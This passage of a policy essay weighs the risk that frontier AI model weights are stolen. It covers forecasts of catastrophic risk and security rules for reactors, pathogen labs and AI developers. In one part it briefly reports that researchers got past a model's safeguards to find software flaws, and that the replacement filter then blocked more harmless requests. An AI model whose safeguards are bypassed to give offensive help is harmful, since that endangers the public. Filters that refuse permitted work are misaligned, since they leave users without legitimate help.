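*Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a separate study from 2024, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045. The experts put the probability at 5% and the superforecasters at 1%. The experts were again more worried, but the two groups have disagreed less about nuclear weapons than about AI, probably partly because nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years.

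### A rough price for keeping weights closed

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* comes fairly close to estimating the value of protecting model weights. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 good general forecasters, about the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

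Most participants thought that was years away. But tests in April 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists, so part of the condition was met before the study came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts how much precautions would reduce the risk. They thought that keeping models closed, making their safeguards harder to bypass and screening orders for synthetic DNA would together bring the risk close to its original level. If so, these measures would prevent at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since 1.2 percentage points of 100,000 is 1,200.

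Protecting weights from theft provides only part of that benefit. The study compared closed models with models anyone can download, but a thief may not share the stolen copy. DNA screening would also still work after a theft.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results of the experiment with 153 novices better than specialists in biosecurity and virology did. After seeing the results, most of the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also thought that risk would only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, evidently because they expect laboratory skill to be one obstacle among several.

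### Bets on a theft

Forecasts of weight theft itself are scarce and poor. In May 2026, bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack had taken a model's weights. Only 36 people or bots had traded. One bot betting against this put the chance at 18%, because a thief would have to succeed and the company would then have to admit it.

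With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there has been no such disclosure. The bettors were forecasting an announcement, so its absence is only weak evidence about thefts that stay secret.

A broader Metaculus question, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier lab be stolen or leaked before 2030?*, had six forecasters in December 2024, too few for an average to be useful. It also counts leaks by employees and customers, and it includes frontier companies' old and minor models, so it could resolve yes without anyone obtaining a dangerous model.

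Even an accurate forecast of theft would cover only the first step toward a catastrophe. People also need to know how likely a stolen model is to reach a group that wants mass death, and how much it would help that group. AI systems may soon make forecasts on such conditional questions easy to get. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but how well they handle conditional ones is still unclear.

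### Too slow on AI, right about the economy

The people who made these estimates have a poor record on AI progress. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

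Forecasters continued to misjudge AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and AI did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved it in less than two years.

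Todd also makes forecasts and reports his own errors. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath and fairly close on several other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters here because hacking is one of the abilities that would make a stolen model dangerous.

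Todd also points out that he and most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and it hasn't had any. People can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating its effects, including how many people it will kill.

Forecasters who estimated AI risk in 2022 probably assumed slower progress than has happened since. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume human-level AI by 2070. In the 2026 survey, the experts' estimate of the century-long risk of catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress. Adjusting for faster progress alone could therefore raise a 2022 estimate of AI risk several-fold.

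The superforecasters' estimates still deserve weight alongside the experts', because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. Accuracy on those questions also had almost no correlation with how pessimistic people were about long-term risk.

Some newer forecasts may still underestimate how fast AI is progressing. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030. By October, Todd thought his forecast of six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 was on track.

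### Nuclear terrorism, from "more likely than not" to one in a million

People have estimated the chance of a similar threat, nuclear terrorism. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* that on current policy, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that he estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at about 20% a year.

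John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, came to a very different answer in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He listed 20 things a terrorist group would have to do, such as obtaining the uranium, getting it out of the country, recruiting people who could build a bomb and keeping them quiet. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the whole plan would work about once in a million attempts. If each had a one-in-three chance, which he considered more realistic, it would work about once in 3.5 billion.

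In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 85 security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The average answer was 29% and the median 20%, and about four in five thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry one out. In a 2006 paper, Matthew Bunn also got 29%, for nuclear terrorism over a decade, by multiplying illustrative values for a handful of factors. His estimate shows that breaking a risk into steps doesn't have to produce a tiny number.

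No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon since these estimates were made. The last column of the table shows how likely that would be if each estimate had been right and the risk had stayed constant.

| Estimate | Event | Chance of no attack up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin (2007): 20% a year | Nuclear explosion in an American or European city | About 1% |
| Allison (2004): over 50% in ten years | Terrorist nuclear attack on the United States | Below 22% |
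| Lugar survey (2005): average 29% in ten years | Nuclear attack anywhere, by anyone | 48% |
| Mueller (2010): 1 in a million per attempt | A terrorist group's bomb plot succeeds | Almost 100% |

The years since have almost ruled out a constant risk as high as Garwin's. They are weaker evidence against Allison's estimate. Someone who thought in 2004 that Allison and a sceptic like Mueller were equally likely to be right should now give Allison about an 18% chance of being right. The record can't distinguish Mueller's figure from, say, 1% a decade, because 22 years without an attack would be unsurprising under either.

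Allison can fairly reply that his forecast assumed no change of course, and governments then spent heavily on securing uranium and hunting al-Qaeda. The forecast may look wrong because people acted on it, but nobody can know what would have happened over those two decades without the precautions.

By 2022 opinion had moved far from Allison's forecast. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon, used by anyone, would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. Some participants doubted that terrorists could get a usable weapon without a state's help. They also struggled to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and one team found that its answers could differ by a factor of ten or more depending on which reasonable starting point it chose. The probability of model weight theft is hard to estimate for the same reason, since there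 are no known cases.

Mueller's method deserves as much suspicion as Allison's intuition. The estimate depends on how many steps the plan is divided into, since each extra step with a 50% chance of success halves the overall probability. The steps also aren't independent, because a group with state backing would find all 20 easier.

Suppose 5% of groups have help of that kind and get past each of Mueller's steps 90% of the time, while the others manage 50%. The average group then has a 52% chance at each step, and multiplying that across all 20 steps gives about 1 in 480,000. But the groups with help get through all 20 steps 12% of the time, so the chance for a group picked at random is about 1 in 160, roughly 3,000 times higher than the figure from multiplying the averages.

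### A worked example for a stolen model

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. For a small group that wants mass death, that becomes:

**Expected deaths a year = chance of a theft × chance that a willing group gets the model × chance that the model's help is decisive × deaths**

Each probability must be conditional on all the earlier events having happened. The second includes the ability to run the model. The model is "decisive" if the group carries out an attack that would have failed without it.

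The following figures are illustrative, and no evidence establishes any of them. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals a frontier model, a 2% chance that the copy reaches a group willing to attempt a mass-casualty attack, and a 5% chance that it gives the group decisive help, the combined chance is 1 in 20,000 a year. If the attack would kill 10 million people, the expected loss is 500 deaths a year.

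| Assumption | Chance a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| One factor three times higher | about 1 in 6,700 | 1,500 |
| One factor three times lower | 1 in 60,000 | about 170 |
| All three chances three times higher | about 1 in 740 | 13,500 |
| All three chances three times lower | 1 in 540,000 | about 19 |

Even threefold uncertainty about each factor compounds to a 729-fold range in the final estimate, and the actual uncertainty about each factor is probably larger.

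Tripling any factor in a product triples the result, so the factor people know least about matters most. For the probability, that is surely the second factor, the chance that a willing group gets the stolen copy. This is close to impossible if a spy agency locks its copy away, but quite likely if a thief posts it online. If thieves posted one stolen copy in ten online, and half of those reached a willing group, the factor would be 5% instead of 2%. Few people have tried mass killing with germs, which is a reason to choose a lower number, but that record comes from a time without capable AI.

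Expected deaths also depend on the size of the attack, which is even more uncertain. An attack that killed 10,000 people would lower the expected loss to half a death a year, while one that killed a tenth of humanity would raise it to about 40,000 a year.

That last figure can be roughly compared with the tournament's forecasts. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons is about 1 in 2,000 a year. With at least 800 million deaths in such a catastrophe, that means about 400,000 expected deaths a year. Their 0.8% for engineered pathogens means about 80,000. On the starting values, terrorists with a stolen model would be a very small part of the world's catastrophic risk, unless their attack could be as bad as the disasters in the tournament.

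The estimate for theft by a state doesn't require a willing group, but the theft has to cause a disaster that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If the chance of a theft is still 5% a year, and one theft in 1,000 leads to a war that kills 100 million people, the probability is again 1 in 20,000 a year, but the expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, ten times as much. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but it shows how state theft could account for most of the expected deaths even if war after a theft is very unlikely. Neither estimate puts any value on avoiding a permanent dictatorship.

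### Linked and repeated thefts

The formula is correct only if the factors are conditional on one another. People tend to fill it with averages, which gives the wrong result when the same circumstances raise several factors together. A more capable model would probably be more useful to a killer, attract more thieves, and arrive when other AI tools make break-ins easier.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the bad one, the three chances are 9%, 3.8% and 9%. In the good one, they are 1%, 0.2% and 1%. The averages are 5%, 2% and 5%, as in the worked example. But the risk is about 1 in 3,200 a year in the bad future and almost zero in the good one, so the overall risk is about 1 in 6,500 a year, about three times the figure from multiplying the averages.

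The link can also be negative, since the states best able to steal a model are among the least likely to want a plague. If the 2% came from a survey of terrorists, it would not account for this.

A yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 would add up to about 1 in 1,000 over 20 years if it stayed constant, but one theft changes the chance of another. A spy who is still inside the network after taking one model has far more than a 5% chance of getting the next. If the company discovers the theft, it will tighten its security, which lowers the chance again.

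One theft can also lead to many attempts. If a leaked file reaches ten groups willing to attack, each with an independent 5% chance of getting decisive help from it, the chance that at least one gets such help is about 40%, eight times the chance for a single group. A formula that assumes one theft, one holder and one attack omits the most worrying outcome, in which anyone can download a dangerous model before defenders are ready.

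### Acting on a number nobody trusts

The simplest way to use these figures is to compare a precaution's expected benefit with its cost. If better security halved the chance of theft, it would save an expected 250 lives a year on the starting values. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the improvement would be worth a little over $3 billion a year. It would be worth about $120 million a year with all three chances at the low end, and nearly $90 billion with all three at the high end.

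That range is very wide, but some decisions are the same at either end. For Anthropic, $120 million a year is small compared with its computing bill. If that sum would halve the chance of theft, the company should spend it even if the most optimistic figures here are right. Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre, or how many people can copy the weights, may well cost less than that. Where the true figure falls in the range matters much more for the isolated, purpose-built systems that RAND calls for at its highest security level, which could cost billions and slow research down.

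Caution works better as a reason to spend somewhat more than the expected value suggests, particularly on measures that don't create a new danger, than as a rule to prepare for the worst case and ignore the probabilities. Some people prefer that rule because nobody knows the probabilities. It has some merit when a loss is permanent, since a society can recover from spending too much on security but not from extinction. But every option has a worst case. Locking the best models away from almost everyone guards against thieves but makes it easier for an executive or a president to misuse them. Cass Sunstein made the general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule of precaution forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

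The other complaint is that expected value can justify anything. If a disaster would be bad enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a wallet by promising an astronomical reward for it, which he can raise to outweigh any amount of doubt.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year. An American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident is around 1 in 8,000, and people accept seat belts as a reasonable precaution. The objection has more force when someone multiplies a small chance of permanent dictatorship by trillions of possible future people, because the result then depends entirely on the size of the imagined stake. A sensible check is to redo the calculation counting only people alive today, and the cheap precautions described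 above still look worthwhile on that basis.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument gives a very low probability, the chance that the argument is wrong can be far larger than that probability. If Mueller's reasoning had even a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, we could learn almost nothing from his one in 3.5 billion beyond "probably very unlikely". The same applies to the 1 in 540,000 at the bottom of the worked example, so a company that used it to justify guarding its weights poorly would be trusting the arithmetic far too much.

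## How the rules for AI compare with those for reactors and pathogens

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a US federal agency, sets security requirements for nuclear power plants rather than letting owners rely on their own risk estimates. It defines the attack that a plant must be able to defeat and then tests the plant with a mock attack. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens get less specific instructions, but they have to register, vet their staff and report anything that goes missing. AI companies have had legal duties to protect their model weights only since 2025, and in the United States these duties mostly require them to describe their security measures.

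### The attack a nuclear plant must defeat

The NRC calls its imagined attack the design basis threat. The public version describes a well-trained group, willing to kill and die, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. The group may attack from several directions at once, and an employee may give it information or switch off alarms. The plant must also be ready for a truck bomb and a cyberattack. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and other details secret.

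Under a 1967 rule, reactor owners do not have to defend against attacks by an enemy of the United States, because national defence is the government's job. By that logic, an AI company that can't stop a major state's top-priority operation is not necessarily negligent, but some part of the government then has to take on that defence.

The NRC stages a mock assault on each plant at least once every three years. The attackers carry weapons that fire laser beams, and they win if they could have destroyed enough equipment to damage the reactor core. In the 1990s these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants, even though the owners had months of notice. The attackers have seldom won since the NRC redesigned the programme in 2004, which may be because the guards have improved or because the tests are too gentle. For some years the security company Wackenhut supplied the mock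 attackers and also guarded nearly half the plants.

A scheduled exercise can't test how guards behave on an ordinary night. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already received a warning about the sleeping guards but failed to confirm it, and acted only after a television station obtained the video.

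Anyone who works without an escort at a US nuclear plant needs an FBI criminal record check and a psychological assessment, and is subject to random drug tests. Supervisors also watch for changes in behaviour. Sharif Mobley, an American, passed these checks and worked as a labourer at several plants before Yemen arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Nobody has shown that he did any harm at the plants.

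Owners must report missing nuclear material within an hour of discovering the loss, but they may not discover it for years. In 2000 the Millstone plant in Connecticut found that it could not account for two spent fuel rods, which had probably been gone for about 20 years. They most likely went to a waste site by mistake. The NRC fined the owner $288,000.

No attack has ever released radiation from an American nuclear plant. This record is hard to interpret because few people may have tried, and the same is true of the lack of known thefts of AI model weights. The nuclear industry estimated that it spent more than $2 billion extra on security after the September 11 attacks.

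A factory that handles bomb-grade uranium is a closer match for an AI company than a nuclear power plant is. The rules for power plants mainly concern sabotage, because nobody can make a nuclear bomb directly from their fuel. Only two private sites in the United States handle bomb-grade uranium, and they must also defeat attackers trying to steal it.

### Registering germs

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous germs, and after the 2001 anthrax letters it extended the rules to cover possession.

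The US government now lists about 60 germs and toxins, and roughly 230 organisations have registered to hold them. The FBI checks everyone who seeks access and turns away people with felony convictions, illegal drug users and most citizens of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, have also had to judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for problems. No rule specifies what kind of attacker a laboratory must defend against. Each laboratory assesses its own risks and writes a security plan, which inspectors review about every three years, but they don't stage mock assaults to test it.

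A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release as soon as it discovers one. From 2004 to 2010 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received 727 such reports. It confirmed no thefts and one loss, but 11 laboratory workers had caught infections. In 2007 the CDC suspended Texas A&M University's work on listed germs after the university failed to report an infection, and the university later paid $1 million.

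The worst failures involved germs that their owners didn't know they had. In 2014 a government scientist found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. Over 12 years, a US Army laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories because its staff thought they had killed the bacteria.

Counting samples is also weak protection against theft, because a thief can take an amount too small to be noticed and grow as much as they like from it. In this respect a pathogen is more like a computer file than a bar of uranium, and regulators rely on controlling who has access to it.

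The rules have made research more expensive. In a 2010 study of anthrax and Ebola research, Beatrice Dias and colleagues found that each published paper took two to five times as much government funding after the new laws as before. The laws may not explain the whole increase, because Congress was greatly expanding the field's funding at the time and some of the money went to newcomers and new buildings.

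### Who pays after a nuclear accident

A bad nuclear accident could cost more than any power company owns. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Congress has since amended it, victims draw on two layers of money:

1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's reactors share the rest, up to about $166 million for each reactor, in yearly instalments.

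With about 95 reactors, that makes a fund of roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that amount, the owners owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do. The fund covers terrorism but not acts of war.

Insurers paid about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the second layer has never been needed. It would not have been enough for Fukushima, where compensation alone has passed 10 trillion yen, around $70 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the public carries the risk of a larger disaster. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it was worth less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity.

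The shared layer gives every owner a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute through which they inspect each other's plants. AI companies have no comparable stake in a competitor's security, and could easily benefit if a theft damaged a rival.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how it protects "unreleased model weights" from outsiders and insiders. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply with weak security if it promises nothing stronger. Developers can also redact details that would help a thief.

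SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a model in March and the developer notices a week later, the developer has no duty under the law to tell the state. If a terrorist group obtains the copy and kills people with it in September, the duty begins then, provided somebody connects the attack with the theft. By that time an equally good model might be free to download, and a warning would come too late for anyone to prepare.

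New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule than California's. The 2025 text counted theft of weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt (New York State Senate, 2025). The governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment, as introduced, adopted California's condition of death or injury (New York State Senate, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For comparison, Anthropic was spending $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

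The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Large private developers must also tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, which could help officials spot a foreign government buying influence.

Illinois uses the same definition of a reportable theft, according to the Illinois General Assembly, but its law adds outside audits from 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the auditors must be independent and know about frontier models, and developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditors will assess compliance with the law and internal controls. These checks could expose a company that doesn't follow its own security plan, but they are not the same as testing its security by trying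 to break in.

Victims cannot sue under New York's law or Illinois's. They could still sue for ordinary negligence, though a developer would argue that the thief caused the harm. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would shield developers that publish safety documents from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. That is almost the reverse of Price-Anderson, which limits what the owner pays but guarantees victims a fund.

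### Five days in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details the security requirements and offers companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. They must run background checks on people who could get at unreleased weights, or show that another measure works equally well. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. In the example above, European officials would know by the middle of March.

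The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

### What the companies promise

The companies' frameworks describe attackers in more detail than the American laws do. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, lists the kinds of thieves it is meant to stop.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties each dangerous ability to one of RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research, reflecting the company's view that a self-improving model would be more valuable to steal. But SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or well-resourced terrorists, who are among the most important groups to keep away from a model that could help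 make biological weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, calls for stronger security once a model reaches its "High" level of danger. It lists principles such as layered defences and tight access control, but doesn't specify what kind of attacker they must stop. All three companies can rewrite these documents, as Anthropic has done.

### An accord about how models behave

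On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). They promised four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

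In December the companies agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to hold the first board review by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

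The accord described in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) would do little about theft. The wording in that article covers what models can do and whether they break into other systems, not whether anybody can steal them. Controls that keep a model from reaching outside systems might also make it harder to send weights out, but only as a side effect.

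Congress had heard about the gap months earlier, at a House hearing in April. Representative Ro Khanna asked whether distillation was the main way that China would obtain American models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute replied that model weights were also at risk, and that the United States was "not in a position to safeguard" them if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). He recommended $50–100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

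### The 18 days without Fable

The US government has used one emergency power over frontier models, for reasons unrelated to theft. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

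The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique over 99% of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often.

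The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the order most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, which allows officials to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials have often done this for shipments of chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

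The order shows that the US government can have a frontier model switched off within hours, which would be useful if intruders had taken over the developer's own service. But it worked because Anthropic held the weights and obeyed, so it could not have disabled a stolen copy.

### The three sets of rules side by side

| | Nuclear power plant | Laboratory with the most dangerous germs | Frontier AI developer |
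|---|---|---|---|
| Named attacker | Armed, trained group with inside help; enemy states excluded | None; each laboratory assesses its own risks | None in US state laws; under the EU code, the developer names its own |
| Outside testing | Mock assault at least every three years | Inspection about every three years | Audits in Illinois from 2028; auditors under the voluntary accord |
| Staff vetting | FBI check, psychological assessment, drug tests | FBI check and continuing assessment | None in US state laws; background checks in the EU code |
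| Duty to report a theft | Within an hour | Immediately | In US states, only after death or injury; within five days under the EU code |
| Liability | Shared fund of about $16 billion | Ordinary negligence law | Ordinary negligence law |
| Plan for after a loss | Evacuation plans and regular exercises | Written plan and yearly drill | Developers describe their own response |

### Which gaps make sense

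Some of the difference is reasonable, because reactors change slowly. A rule about fences can last for decades, while a list of required software protections could be out of date within a year. But the NRC's approach avoids much of this problem, because it defines the attacker and leaves the owner to work out the defence. A law could similarly require an AI company to show that it can defend against attacks by criminal syndicates and its own employees, and leave defence against the strongest states to a joint effort with the government.

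The lack of a rule requiring companies to report thefts to a federal agency is the hardest difference to defend. A confidential call would take little effort, and the agency could warn software makers and hospitals while there was still time. The main worry is that companies required to report every theft might look less hard for them. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by punishing companies much more heavily for concealing a theft than for suffering one, and California and New York already keep incident reports out of public records. Stock market rules would partly fill the gap. Anthropic has filed to sell shares, and in 2023 US regulators adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. But that disclosure is meant for investors, and it may also alert the thief.

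Mock attacks would be cheap too. Start-ups have already broken into parts of OpenAI and Anthropic in security tests. A regulator could hire such teams to try to steal the weights, see the results directly, and avoid Wackenhut's conflict of interest.

Vetting is more delicate because many of the best AI researchers come from abroad, including China. A rule that shut them out would deprive developers of talent and probably send some of it to competitors. Vetting only the few people who can copy weights would do much less damage than vetting entire companies. Gekker and colleagues list vetting designed for AI staff among the work still to do. The experts they consulted also ranked shared incident response plans third for value for money. Such a plan could specify whom a company calls after a theft and who uses the original model to look for the flaws that the thief will find.

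Price-Anderson would be difficult to copy for AI. Five developers paying $166 million each would raise only $830 million, and each would have to pay $3.2 billion to match the nuclear fund. Investigators can also trace radiation to a reactor, but they may never learn that a stolen model helped with an attack.

### What stricter rules would cost

For the largest companies, cost is the weakest objection to such rules. The nuclear industry spread its $2 billion over many plants and years, and Anthropic spends several times that on computing in a quarter. Lost research time is a stronger objection. If AI research slowed as much as work on anthrax and Ebola may have, a developer that followed the rules could fall behind one that didn't, possibly in another country. Rules that apply only to the model weights would avoid most of this delay, because few researchers need to copy the weights.

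Strict rules also favour firms that can afford large security departments. The states deal with this by reserving most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which spares start-ups but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that such companies may need a separate law.

The fear of state control has become more concrete since June. Officials showed that they could take a product away from everyone without publishing a reason, and in August they declined to release the framework they use to test frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics feared a de facto licensing system that would give some firms a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants to put a civilian agency in charge, one whose actions people can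 see and question.

Amodei has asked for a law that lets the government block dangerous models, with limits to prevent abuse of that power. The law would also make developers secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the June order followed no such process. Anthropic has an interest in predictable rules, but the nuclear example supports its objection. The NRC keeps the details of its imagined attacker secret, but it publishes its regulations, and reactor owners can challenge penalties in court.
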